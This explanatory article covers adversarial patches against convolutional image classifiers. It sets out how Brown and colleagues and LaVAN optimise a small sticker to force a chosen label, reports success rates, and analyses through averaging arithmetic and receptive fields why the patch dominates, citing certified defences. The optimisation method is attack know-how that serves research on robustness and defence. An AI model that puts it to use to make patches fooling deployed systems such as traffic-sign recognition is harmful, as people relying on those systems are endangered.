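# How a small image region comes to dominate a convolutional classifier's prediction

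## How a convolutional classifier reaches a label, and what a patch does to it

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker has optimised so that an image classifier gives a wrong label. The patch doesn't have to be hidden, so it can be a garish printed sticker. Such a sticker can cover a few percent of a photograph, leave the main object in full view, and still determine the label. The attacker changes nothing inside the classifier, so the patch's influence must come from how the classifier turns pixels into a label.

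An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Much of the research on patches uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, with 1.28 million for training. Researchers first used patches to attack convolutional neural networks, which apply small filters across an image and build larger patterns out of smaller ones.

### From pixels to a label

ResNet-50, for example, is a fifty-layer convolutional classifier from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). Its input is a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each stored as three numbers for red, green and blue.

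The first layer slides a set of filters over this grid. A filter is a small block of learned weights. At each position the layer multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products, an operation called convolution, and then replaces any negative result with zero. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, write the step as

$$f_{i,j,k} = \max(w_k \cdot x_{i,j},\ 0)$$

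where $x_{i,j}$ is the piece of the input centred on position $(i,j)$ and $w_k$ holds the weights of filter $k$. (ResNet-50 also normalises the sums before it discards the negative ones.) The output is a feature map, a grid of numbers with one channel for each filter. All the channel values at one location of the grid make up that location's feature vector. If the filters respond to edges and colours, for example, the feature vector at a location records how strongly each edge and colour is present there.

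Later layers do the same thing to feature maps instead of pixels. As the image moves through ResNet-50, the grid gets coarser and the feature vectors get longer. The first convolution produces a 112 by 112 grid with 64 channels. A pooling step, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, reduces the grid to 56 by 56, and the following stages reduce it to 28, 14 and finally 7 locations a side, with 2,048 channels at each location in the last map. Neighbouring locations in that map are 32 pixels apart in the photograph. A feature vector's receptive field is the set of input pixels that can influence it, and it widens with depth. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) points out that two stacked layers of 3 by 3 filters cover 5 by 5 pixels and three cover 7 by 7.

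A ResNet differs from earlier networks in its shortcut connections. Each block of two or three layers computes a correction $F(x)$ to its input $x$ and outputs $F(x) + x$. Kaiming He and colleagues introduced shortcuts because very deep networks were hard to train without them. In their tests, a 34-layer network made more errors than an 18-layer one when neither had shortcuts, and fewer when both did. As a side effect, a large value in a feature map passes to the next block unless the correction offsets it.

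At the end of the last stage the network holds 49 feature vectors, one for each location of the 7 by 7 grid. Three operations turn them into a label:

$$g = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} f_{i,j} \qquad z_c = w_c \cdot g + b_c \qquad p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The first is global average pooling, which averages the 49 vectors into a single vector $g$ for the whole image. The second is a linear layer. For each class $c$, it multiplies $g$ by learned weights $w_c$ and adds a constant $b_c$, the class bias. The result $z_c$ is the logit, the raw score of that class. The softmax function converts the 1,000 logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the class with the highest probability is the label.

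It is easy to read too much into softmax probabilities. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so a class whose logit is 4.6 above that of its only serious rival gets a probability of about 99%. A network that outputs "toaster" at 99% has not necessarily detected toaster features 99 times as strongly as banana features.

Older networks flattened the last feature map into one long list and passed it through fully connected layers, which have separate weights for each location. Lin and colleagues proposed replacing these layers with global average pooling, partly because averaging has no weights to overfit and partly because it discards position, which makes the output less sensitive to where an object sits in the frame. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, their network had an error rate of 10.41% with averaging, 11.59% with a fully connected layer, and 10.88% when that layer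 was regularised. ResNet keeps the averaging and adds a learned linear layer after it.

Inception v3 and VGG16 also matter for the first patch experiments. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) describes the layout of Inception v3, which ends much as ResNet-50 does. It takes an image of 299 by 299 pixels, reduces it to an 8 by 8 grid of 2,048 channels, pools the grid into one vector and applies a linear layer and a softmax. VGG16, Simonyan and Zisserman's sixteen-layer network, is of the older type and ends with three fully connected layers.

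### How an attacker makes a patch

Researchers had known for years before 2017 that tiny changes to an image can alter a classifier's output. In the usual attack, the attacker picks one image and a target class, then follows the gradient, the direction in which small pixel changes raise the target's probability fastest. No pixel may change by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$, so the altered image looks the same to a person. But the attacker needs access to every pixel and has to repeat the work for each new image.

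Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up invisibility and confined the change to one region, within which the pixels could take any colour. They also asked for much more from the result. Their patch was to be universal, meaning that one patch works on many images and at many positions without anyone recomputing it. They wrote $A(p, x, l, t)$ for the image that results from transforming patch $p$ by $t$ (a scaling and a rotation) and pasting it into photograph $x$ at location $l$. They looked for the patch that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

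$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the target class and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over randomly sampled photographs, transformations and locations, so $J(p)$ is the expected log-probability of the target class when patch $p$ is in the photograph.

The attacker randomly chooses a photograph and a position, scale and rotation for the patch, pastes in the current patch, runs the network and reads off the log-probability of the target label, such as "toaster". The attacker then computes how each pixel of the patch should change to raise that number, adjusts the patch a little, and repeats the process with a new random choice. The weights of the network stay fixed. Using the logarithm favors changes that help on photographs where the patch works poorly. Raising the toaster probability from 1% to 10% adds 2.3 to the log-probability,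 while raising it from 90% to 99% adds less than 0.1. Because the background keeps changing, a pattern that works only next to one particular object scores badly on average.

This method does not need much data. In *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), Pintor, Angioni and colleagues published ten patches of 50 by 50 pixels, each for a different target class, which other researchers have since reused. They optimised each patch on just 20 photographs, against three networks at once (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet). Over 5,000 passes, they rotated the patch by up to 22.5 degrees and shifted it by up to 68 pixels from the centre. They minimised the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative of the log-probability above, so this is equivalent to maximising that log-probability. They then pasted the finished patches into 5,000 photographs that they had not used in the optimisation.

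### The banana and the toaster

Brown and colleagues optimised a single toaster patch against five ImageNet networks at once: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They printed it on an ordinary colour printer and photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it. VGG16 labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the printed patch on the table and took another photograph, VGG16 labelled the new one "toaster" with 99% confidence.

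A single tabletop demonstration doesn't give a success rate, so Brown and colleagues also pasted patches digitally at random positions into ImageNet photographs, 400 for each patch size. They compared patches made with access to the network under attack, patches made on four of the five networks and tested on the fifth, and, as a control, an ordinary picture of a toaster. According to *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018), the patches had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of cases when the attacker had access to the network, and about 35% when disguised as something harmless. Brown and colleagues had disguised patches by making them resemble a tie-dye pattern in the shape of a peace sign. Printed patches also worked on a commercial recognition app, but only when they filled a significant fraction of the frame.

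In the control, a picture of a real toaster pasted in at the same size did far worse than the optimised sticker. The sticker's success therefore can't be explained just by saying that the photograph contains a banana and a toaster, and that the classifier, which must choose one, makes a reasonable choice. The optimised pixels must carry something that a picture of a toaster does not, and we need to explain what it is and why the rest of the network does not filter it out.

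The banana photograph was classified by VGG16, which has no global average pooling, so the averaging step cannot have been necessary for the label to change.

### Two percent of the pixels, in a corner

Brown and colleagues wanted an attack that would still work after being printed and photographed. Karmon and colleagues dropped that requirement and asked how little of the image an attack needed to cover. They tested Inception v3 with a 42 by 42 pixel square in a 299 by 299 image, about 2% of the area, and kept it near the corners so that it would not cover the main object. They maximised the gap between the target's logit and the logit of the class currently scored highest, which raises the first while lowering the second, whereas the objective above maximised the target's log-probability.

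Karmon and colleagues ran the attack under two rules about pixel values. The first kept the values within the range of a real image. The second allowed values of any size, which no printer or camera could reproduce, and the researchers compare this to shining a very bright flashlight into someone's eye. Results under the second rule show how the network's arithmetic responds when a small region receives an input of unlimited strength, but only results under the first rule apply to stickers.

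In the first experiment, Karmon and colleagues fitted a separate patch to each combination of image, target class and corner, without restricting the patch's values. The paper reports 100 combinations in one place and 110 in another, and elsewhere counts 75 high-confidence successes out of 100, so the percentages are approximate. In the second experiment, they made transferable patches, one for each of 14 target classes under each rule, by changing the photograph and the position at every step. They tested these patches in the bottom right corner of 100 new photographs.

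| Patch | Pixel values | Target class at 90% confidence or more | Target class on top | Original class no longer on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for one image and position | Unrestricted | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Transferable | Unrestricted | 43% | 89% | 100% |
| Transferable | Valid only | 28.3% | 74.1% | 78.9% |

The last row is the one to compare with the toaster sticker. A patch covering 2% of the pixels, placed in a corner and limited to colours that a real image could contain, produced the attacker's label about three times in four on photographs not used to make it. Confidence fell more than the success rate did, and only 28.3% of attempts reached 90% confidence.

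The single-image patches were fragile. Moving one by a single pixel made the network return to the original label with high confidence, and moving one to another photograph failed unless a border of the surrounding pixels went with it. The transferable patches do not depend on their exact surroundings in this way. When Karmon and colleagues moved the unrestricted ones across the test images in steps of two pixels, the target class scored at least 0.9 in 83% of positions on average. That is well above the 43% they found in the bottom right corner, which suggests that a corner is one of the less effective places for a patch.

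A patch's success also depended heavily on its target class and the class of the photograph. With valid pixel values, the baseball patch produced an average "baseball" score of 0.98 on photographs of bananas, while the volcano patch produced an average "volcano" score of 0.06. On photographs of hatchets, the baseball patch averaged 0.50 and no other patch exceeded 0.07. Karmon and colleagues suggest, but do not claim to have shown, that a class recognisable from local structure, such as a baseball, is easier to fake in a small square than one with a global shape, such as a volcano. The finished patches often looked like miniature versions of their targets, with fur, eyes or beaks, but a test with gradients led Karmon and colleagues to doubt that the patch is the most salient part of the image for the network.

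### Undefended classifiers in 2025 and 2026

These two papers first raised the question, and classifiers still have the weakness they describe. The clearest recent figures come from *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026), which measured undefended classifiers as a baseline for its own defence. On ImageNet, a patch of the kind Brown and colleagues introduced cut a standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 79.45% to 3.0%, and a LaVAN patch cut it from 81.1% to 6.0%. VGG-19's accuracy fell to 0.45% and 0% respectively. *PatchBlock* does not state how large the patches were, so its figures are hard to compare with the earlier ones.

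Weaker attacks do less damage. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, applied the ready-made patches of Pintor and colleagues to ten ImageNet classifiers. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, attacked a ResNet-50 that they had retrained on German traffic signs, with a patch covering 2.4% of the pixels. They fitted the patch to each image in 100 optimisation steps and accepted any wrong label as a success. All three groups tested a ResNet-50:

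| Work | Images and patch | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | ImageNet, patch after Brown and colleagues | 79.45% | 3.0% |
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | ImageNet, LaVAN patch | 81.1% | 6.0% |
| Kumar and Agarwal | ImageNet, ready-made patches optimised on other networks | 82.70% | 60.85% |
| Saxena and colleagues | Traffic signs, patch fitted to each image | 99.2% | 76.6% |

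The ready-made patches show why lost accuracy and hits on the target class should be measured separately. Pintor and colleagues optimised the patches against three networks, including ResNet-18, whose accuracy fell from 76.08% to 29.78% and which predicted the attacker's chosen label 46.11% of the time. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 were not among the three. ResNet-50 lost about 22 points of accuracy but predicted the chosen label only 7.04% of the time. VGG-16's accuracy fell from 78.30% to 46.45%, and it predicted the chosen label 11.74% of the time. So on a network it wasn't optimised against, a patch mostly causes other errors and seldom produces the attacker's label. Some of the lost accuracy is probably due to obstruction, since any square hides part of the picture.

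A patch's effect also depends on its position. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, placed the same ready-made patches on ImageNet photographs across a grid of more than 12,000 positions. At a random position, the patch for the class "plate" changed the label of 39% of the photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. At half the side length, covering about 1.25% of the image, it changed 19%. When they chose the most damaging position for each photograph, the full-sized patch succeeded on 84% and a version of 10 by 10 pixels, covering 0.2% of the image, on 69%. A search over thousands of positions will change the label of any photograph that the classifier was already close to misclassifying, so the 39% is a better measure of what a patch does in general.

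### Four candidate explanations

Researchers have offered four explanations for why so small a region can have this effect, and more than one could be true. The first is that global average pooling doesn't limit how much any single location contributes, so a few very large feature vectors could outweigh all the rest. The second is that receptive fields in the late layers are wide enough for a patch to alter feature vectors far away from it as well as those directly over it. The third is that convolutional classifiers label ordinary photographs largely by adding up evidence from small regions, and a patch supplies a great deal of evidence in one place. Brown and colleagues proposed the fourth, that training with exactly one correct label per image rewards a network for picking out the most prominent item and ignoring everything else.

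## The arithmetic of averaging: when a few locations outweigh the rest

Global average pooling and the multiplication by the class weights $w_c$ that follows it are both linear, so swapping them changes nothing:

$$z_c = w_c \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} f_{i,j}\Big) + b_c = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} \big(w_c \cdot f_{i,j}\big) + b_c$$

The product $w_c \cdot f_{i,j}$ is a local logit, the score for class $c$ computed from the feature vector at location $(i,j)$ alone. An image's logit for class $c$ is therefore exactly the mean of its local logits plus the class bias, whether or not the image contains a patch.

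Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used this rearrangement to find which parts of a photograph a classifier relies on. They plotted the local logits of a class as a heatmap over the image, and set the biases to zero because they had little or no effect on classification. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, a defence against patches, classified each location separately so that they could inspect the results before combining them.

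A local logit belongs to a location in the feature map, not to the square of pixels beneath it. Because receptive fields overlap, a patch can alter local logits at locations it doesn't cover. The arithmetic therefore depends on how many feature vectors the patch can change substantially. Below, a patch "controls" a location if it can substantially change the feature vector there.

### A worked example

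Suppose that in a photograph of a banana, the local logit for "banana" is 2 higher than the one for "toaster" at every location. Leaving biases aside, the image's banana logit is then also 2 higher. Now a patch takes control of $k$ locations and gives "toaster" a lead of $L$ at each. Over the whole image, the toaster's lead is

$$\frac{kL - 2(49-k)}{49}$$

and it is positive when $L > 2(49-k)/k$. A patch that controls one location has to outweigh 48 others and needs a lead above 96 there. A patch that controls nine has 40 to outweigh, and a lead of about 8.9 at each is enough.

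| Locations controlled | Share of the map | Local lead needed to win | Local lead needed for 99% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 96 | 321 |
| 4 | 8% | 22.5 | 79 |
| 9 | 18% | 8.9 | 34 |
| 16 | 33% | 4.1 | 18 |
| 25 | 51% | 1.9 | 11 |

The starting value of 2 is arbitrary and doesn't affect the ratios. One location must favour the toaster 48 times as strongly as an ordinary location favours the banana, and nine locations must each do so about 4.4 times as strongly. If the banana is small and most of the photograph is uninformative background, the banana's average lead is lower. Reducing that average from 2 to 0.5 lowers the lead the toaster needs from 96 to 24 at one location, or from about 8.9 to 2.2 at each of nine.

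Neighbouring locations in ResNet-50's last map are 32 pixels apart, so a patch of 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the image, overlaps four to nine squares of the grid. A typical patch is therefore in the second or third row of the table, even before accounting for receptive fields.

The last column gives the toaster's probability after softmax, assuming that only the banana and the toaster have appreciable probability. Each extra unit of overall logit lead then multiplies the toaster's odds by $e$, about 2.7. With nine locations and a local lead of 9, the toaster's overall lead is 0.02 and its probability is 50.5%. A local lead of 20 raises the overall lead to about 2 and the probability to 88%. At 34, the overall lead is 4.6 and the probability is 99%. So a less than fourfold increase in the local lead takes the network from a near tie to near certainty, even though 40 of its 49 locations still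 favour the banana.

The same numbers suggest why a patch can win often without winning confidently, as the valid-colour patches of Karmon and colleagues did.

### Why a mean gives way to an outlier

Statisticians measure this weakness by an estimator's breakdown point, the smallest fraction of the values that can corrupt the estimate if they go to infinity. *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* (2024) gives it as $1/n$ for the mean of $n$ values and about one half for the median. On a map of 49 locations, one extreme value can move the mean anywhere, while corrupting the median takes 25. According to *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017), one half is the highest possible breakdown point for any estimator that shifts along with the data.

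The architecture sets no upper limit on the values entering the pooling step. In a ResNet block, He and colleagues apply the final rectification after adding the shortcut, which removes negative values but leaves positive ones unchanged. A local logit equals the length of $w_c$, times the length of the feature vector, times the cosine of the angle between them. The attacker cannot change the weights, and a cosine cannot exceed 1, so once the feature vector's direction is as favourable as possible, only a longer vector can raise the local logit further. A real sticker's pixel values lie within a fixed range, which also limits the length of its feature vectors, so "unbounded" here means only that the architecture sets no limit.

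If the network in the worked example took the median of the 49 leads instead of the mean, the banana would still lead by 2, whether the toaster led by 9 or 9,000 at the nine locations the patch controls. The size of the toaster's lead wouldn't matter in a majority vote either. If each location counted as one vote for its higher-scoring class, the banana would win by 40 votes to 9.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, built a classifier on this principle and calculated the lead it needs to withstand a patch. The network receives one block of $s$ by $s$ pixels at a time, with the rest of the image blanked out, and either votes for every class whose logit passes a threshold or abstains. A patch of $m$ by $m$ pixels overlaps $(m+s-1)^2$ of the possible blocks. At worst, each of those blocks switches its vote from the correct class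 to the closest rival, which reduces the lead by two votes. No patch of that size can therefore change the label if the correct class leads by more than $2(m+s-1)^2$ votes.

Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, tightened the condition. Levine and Feizi's version assumes the patch lands where every vote had gone to the correct class. Metzen and Yatsura check each possible position of the patch and count the votes outside its reach. The label is safe if, for every position, the correct class's lead among those votes exceeds the number of locations the patch can reach. In the worked example, the lead is 40 and the patch can reach 9 locations. Their network passes each local score through a step function that outputs only 0 or 1, so a patch cannot change the label by making one score enormous.

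Counting votes protects the label only when the patch can change only a few of them. Xiang and colleagues give the theoretical receptive field of ResNet-50 as 483 by 483 pixels, which is larger than the photograph, so in principle a patch could change all 49 votes, and counting them would guarantee nothing.

Averaging still does well against the older kind of attack, which makes tiny changes to every pixel. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers* (2022) compared it with max pooling, which keeps only the largest value, and found that the changes remaining after average pooling were fairly small and shrank as the feature map grew. In one configuration of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under such an attack was 55.37% with average pooling and 52.87% with max pooling.

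Max pooling would also make a patch attack easier. If the network kept only the highest local logit of each class, a single location would decide the label as soon as its toaster logit exceeded the highest banana logit anywhere on the map, without having to outweigh the 48 other locations. Zhou and colleagues point out that a network trained with max pooling can score well by finding one distinctive part of an object, while averaging rewards it for finding all of them. The two versions of their GoogLeNet had similar classification error rates, 35.0% with averaging and 35.6% with max pooling.

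### From a successful patch to a long feature vector

The worked example took the local leads as given. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, derived what a successful patch must do to the feature vectors themselves. Let $f_{i,j}$ be a feature vector of the clean photograph and $d_{i,j}$ the change that the patch causes in it. Let $t$ be the class the network gives the clean photograph, $a$ the attacker's target, and $n$ the number of locations. The patch succeeds only if it lifts the logit of $a$ above that of $t$:

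$$0 < \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j}\big(w_a\cdot f_{i,j} + w_a\cdot d_{i,j} - w_t\cdot f_{i,j} - w_t\cdot d_{i,j}\big) + b_a - b_t$$

Yu and colleagues drop the biases, which are generally far smaller than the logits. They also drop $w_a\cdot f_{i,j}$, the clean photograph's evidence for the target, arguing that it must be negligible because the network assigned the photograph to $t$. They write each remaining product as two lengths and a cosine, and assume that $w_a$ is no longer than $w_t$, which lets them take out a common factor:

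$$0 < \frac{\|w_t\|}{n}\sum_{i,j}\Big[\|d_{i,j}\|\big(\cos(d_{i,j},w_a)-\cos(d_{i,j},w_t)\big) - \|f_{i,j}\|\cos(f_{i,j},w_t)\Big]$$

At each location, the bracket sets the patch's push towards $a$ and away from $t$ against the clean photograph's evidence for $t$.

Next come the cosines. Yu and colleagues assume that the weight vectors of the two classes are orthogonal. The difference of cosines then cannot exceed $\sqrt{2}$, which it reaches when $d_{i,j}$ points midway between $w_a$ and the exact opposite of $w_t$. They set the difference to this maximum and set $\cos(f_{i,j},w_t)$ to its own maximum of 1. What remains is a condition on average lengths:

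$$\frac{\text{mean}\,\|d_{i,j}\|}{\text{mean}\,\|f_{i,j}\|} > \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

If the patch's effect were spread evenly over the map, changing the feature vector at every location by 0.71 times the length of the average clean vector would meet this condition, and no vector would need to be unusually long. The long vectors arise because the effect is concentrated in a few locations.

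To describe the concentration, Yu and colleagues start from an exact identity. The change in any feature equals its gradient, averaged along the straight line from the clean image to the patched one, multiplied by the change in the pixels. They replace that averaged gradient with the effective receptive field, the typical influence of each pixel on a location, which falls off from the centre roughly like a Gaussian curve. The length of $d_{i,j}$ is then proportional to a quantity $s_{i,j}$, the sum of the patch's pixel changes after weighting each by its typical influence on location $(i,j)$. Combining this with the condition on averages gives

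$$\frac{\max\,\|d_{i,j}\|}{\text{mean}\,\|f_{i,j}\|} > \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\frac{\max\, s_{i,j}}{\text{mean}\, s_{i,j}}$$

The last fraction measures how concentrated the patch's influence is. On a 7 by 7 map it is 49 if all the influence falls on one location, about 5.4 if nine locations share it equally, and 1 if it is spread evenly over the map. The corresponding bounds are 34.6, 3.9 and 0.71. The bound for one location agrees with the worked example, where the usual lead for the banana becomes a lead 48 times as large for the toaster. That is a change of 49 times the usual lead, and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ converts leads into lengths.

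For a ResNet-50 and a patch covering 5% of the image, Yu and colleagues calculate a bound of 2.2, the value the formula gives when about 16 locations share influence equally. The ratio they measured exceeded 2.2 on 99.2% of their test images, but it would have exceeded any smaller bound at least as often.

Yu and colleagues extend the argument to earlier layers by treating a convolution as a one-dimensional linear filter and computing the filter that would undo it. The inverse filter's response decays exponentially with distance, so a concentrated disturbance in a layer's output suggests a concentrated disturbance in its input. This argument is looser than the one for the last map because it leaves out rectification, which no filter can undo. They conclude only that earlier maps "may" also contain long vectors near the patch.

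### Which assumptions are doubtful

Ignoring the biases is the safest of these steps, since Zhou and colleagues set them to zero with little effect. Orthogonal class weights are also plausible for unrelated classes. ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels for 1,000 classes, so all the weight vectors can be orthogonal, and Yu and colleagues state that they approximately are in common networks. The weight vectors for two breeds of dog are probably more alike. If the cosine between them is 0.5, the maximum difference of cosines falls from 1.41 to 1, and the patch has to cause a change about 40% larger.

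For similar classes, however, another assumption fails in the opposite direction, making the attacker's task easier, because a clean photograph of one breed already contains evidence for the other. More generally, the network can choose $t$ even when there is substantial evidence for $a$. If there are only two classes, with logits of 20 and 15.4, the first gets a probability of 99%, although the second logit is 77% as large.

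The assumption about the lengths of the weight vectors is also questionable. Yu and colleagues justify it by saying the attacker can choose the target. But a universal toaster patch has one target and has to work on photographs of every class, so the assumption holds only for classes whose weight vectors are at least as long as the toaster's.

The cosines matter more, because they decide whether 2.2 is a lower bound. A true lower bound must assume the values most favorable to the attacker. Setting the difference of cosines to $\sqrt{2}$ favors the attacker, probably generously, since rectified features cannot go below zero and a long change therefore cannot point far in any negative direction. But setting $\cos(f_{i,j},w_t)$ to 1 puts the attacker at a disadvantage, because it makes the clean evidence as strong as possible. If the real cosine were 0.5 and nothing else changed, the bound would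 drop to 1.1. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that real networks generally reach neither limit. They rely on the ratio of the two, which stays the same if both fall short by the same factor. The 2.2 is therefore best read as an estimate of the typical requirement.

I think the weakest assumption is that a patch's influence has the same spatial profile in every image, which does not follow from the algebra.

 

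Yu and colleagues base this assumption on earlier work suggesting that a universal perturbation contains dominant features and that the photograph behind it acts as little more than noise. But the effective receptive field is an average over ordinary inputs, and an attacker optimises a patch to produce an extraordinary response. Yu and colleagues point out that the assumption also fails outright for a patch fitted to a single image. Their defence, which shortens overlong feature vectors, nevertheless lost only 7.7 points of accuracy against such patches, and they do not settle why.

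The derivation also holds only if the patch is much smaller than the image, since a large patch's influence is less concentrated. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) found that the same defence stopped protecting a person detector once patches reached 1.5 times their usual relative size.

### VGG16 has no average to corrupt

VGG16, the network in the banana photograph, does not fit this account. Its last feature map, a 7 by 7 grid with 512 channels, feeds a fully connected layer with 4,096 outputs, each of the form

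$$h = \max\Big(\sum_{i,j} v_{i,j}\cdot f_{i,j} + b,\ 0\Big)$$

with a separate weight vector $v_{i,j}$ for every location. Another layer of 4,096 outputs follows, and then the layer that produces the 1,000 logits. Because of the rectification in between, a VGG16 logit is not a mean of local logits, and Yu and colleagues' derivation does not apply to it. To draw their heatmaps for a VGG network, Zhou and colleagues had to remove the fully connected layers, put average pooling in their place and retrain, which raised the error rate from 31.2% to 33.4%.

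When Simonyan and Zisserman tested their networks on images larger than 224 by 224 pixels, they treated the first fully connected layer as a 7 by 7 filter, slid it across the enlarged feature map and averaged the class scores from all positions. On a 224 by 224 image, the filter fits in only one position, so there is nothing to average.

Brown and colleagues optimised the patch on VGG16 as well, so its success against that network did not merely carry over from networks with pooling.

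Part of the outlier argument still applies. Lin and colleagues observe that average pooling and a fully connected layer both apply a linear transformation to the flattened feature map. Pooling uses fixed, equal weights, while a fully connected layer learns its weights. The sum inside $h$ thus has 49 unbounded contributions, so one very long feature vector can dominate it as it can a mean. The later layers of VGG16 could in principle have learned to discount such an extreme value, but they did not for the toaster sticker.

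## How far a patch's influence spreads through the layers

In the worked example, the local lead a patch needed fell steeply as the patch controlled more locations of the last feature map. The number of locations it can control depends on the network's receptive fields, and the two usual ways of measuring a receptive field give very different results.

### The theoretical receptive field

The width of the theoretical receptive field, which includes every pixel with any influence on a feature vector, depends on the filter width $k$ of each layer and on the layer's stride $s$, the number of grid positions the filter moves between one output and the next. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) gives the calculation in two lines:

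$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\, j_{l-1} \qquad j_l = j_{l-1}\, s_l$$

Here $r_l$ is the width of the receptive field after layer $l$, and $j_l$ is the distance in pixels between neighbouring locations in that layer's output. Both start at 1. A filter of width 3 reaches one location further on each side, so it widens the field by twice the current spacing. In ResNet-50, this adds 8 pixels early in the network, where locations are 4 pixels apart, and 64 pixels in the last stage, where they are 32 apart.

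Each block of ResNet-50 contains one 3 by 3 filter layer between two 1 by 1 layers. The 1 by 1 layers don't enlarge the receptive field, because $k-1$ is zero when the filter width $k$ is 1. The shortcuts don't enlarge it either, because the path with the largest field determines its size.

| Part of ResNet-50 | Layers that widen the field | Spacing before the filter | Field width afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
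| First convolution | one, 7 by 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Pooling | one, 3 by 3 | 2 | 11 |
| First stage | three, 3 by 3 | 4 | 35 |
| Second stage | four, 3 by 3 | 8 | 99 |
| Third stage | six, 3 by 3 | 16 | 291 |
| Fourth stage | three, 3 by 3 | 32 | 483 |

The result matches the 483 pixels that Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) obtained with an automatic tool in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*. A field that wide covers the whole 224-pixel photograph from every location in the last map. Inception v3's field, at 1,311 pixels, exceeds its input by even more, while VGG16's, at 212 pixels, is slightly narrower than its input.

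The size of ResNet-50's receptive field varies a little with the implementation. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) gives 427 pixels for the version in torchvision, a widely used software library. In that version, the first 3 by 3 filter of each later stage also halves the grid, so it still operates on the finer grid. Xiang and colleagues quote 483 pixels, although they attacked the torchvision model. The difference hardly matters for patches, because a 427-pixel field centred on one corner of the photograph misses only the ten rows and ten columns farthest from that corner.

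### How many locations a patch can touch

Xiang and colleagues turned the field's width into a limit on the number of locations a patch can affect. Consider one row of locations whose fields are $r$ pixels wide and start $s$ pixels apart, where $s$ is now the spacing in the final map. Suppose a patch overlaps exactly $n$ neighbouring fields and is as wide as it can be without touching another. Its left edge then lies on the last pixel of the first field, and its right edge lies just before the field that follows the $n$-th. The patch is therefore $ns - r + 1$ pixels wide. Solving for $n$ and rounding up gives the largest number of locations per side that a patch of width $p$ can touch:

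$$n = \left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

A square patch covering 3% of a 224 by 224 photograph is about 39 pixels wide. For ResNet-50, the bound is $521/32$, which rounds up to 17 locations a side. The map has only 7 locations a side, so the patch can touch all of them. With the 427-pixel field, the bound is 15, which is still more than 7.

BagNet-17 is a variant of ResNet-50 that replaces many of the 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters. This shrinks its receptive field to 17 pixels but lowers its accuracy somewhat. Its last feature map measures 26 by 26, and neighboring locations in that map correspond to points 8 pixels apart in the image.

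| Network | Field width | Spacing | Bound per side | Locations within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 483 | 32 | 17 | all 49 |
| VGG16 | 212 | 32 | 8 | all 49 from the centre, 25 from a corner |
| BagNet-17 | 17 | 8 | 7 | 49 of 676 |

The same patch can affect only 7% of BagNet-17's map. The bound rises to 9 cells per side for BagNet-33, with its 33-pixel receptive field, and falls to 6 for BagNet-9. In *DetectorGuard*, Xiang and Mittal (2021) reuse the formula to protect object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them.

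Averaging is not safe even when a patch has a short reach, because it does not limit how large the value at any one location can be. In BagNet-17, the 49 affected locations must outweigh 627 others, so by the reasoning of the worked example, each must favour the toaster about 12.8 times as strongly as an ordinary location favours the banana. The attacker therefore has to produce conspicuously large values, whereas in ResNet-50, a patch that fully controlled every location it can touch would need no outliers.

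The bound counts a location as affected even when the patch overlaps only one pixel at the edge of that location's receptive field.

### Why the centre of the field counts for more

In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured the influence of each pixel in a feature's receptive field by the partial derivative $\partial y/\partial x$, the rate at which the feature $y$ changes when the pixel $x$ changes slightly. The effective receptive field is the region where this influence is not negligible.

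Pixels near the centre of a feature's receptive field have more influence on the feature because more paths lead from them to it. Suppose a single row of pixels passes through a stack of layers with stride 1 and no rectification, each with a filter of width 3 whose weights all equal one. The derivative of the feature with respect to a pixel is then the number of paths from that pixel to the feature. After two layers, the five pixels in the field have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths. After three layers, the seven pixels have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. After ten layers, the field is 21 pixels wide, and the middle pixel has 8,953 paths, compared with one for the pixel at either end.

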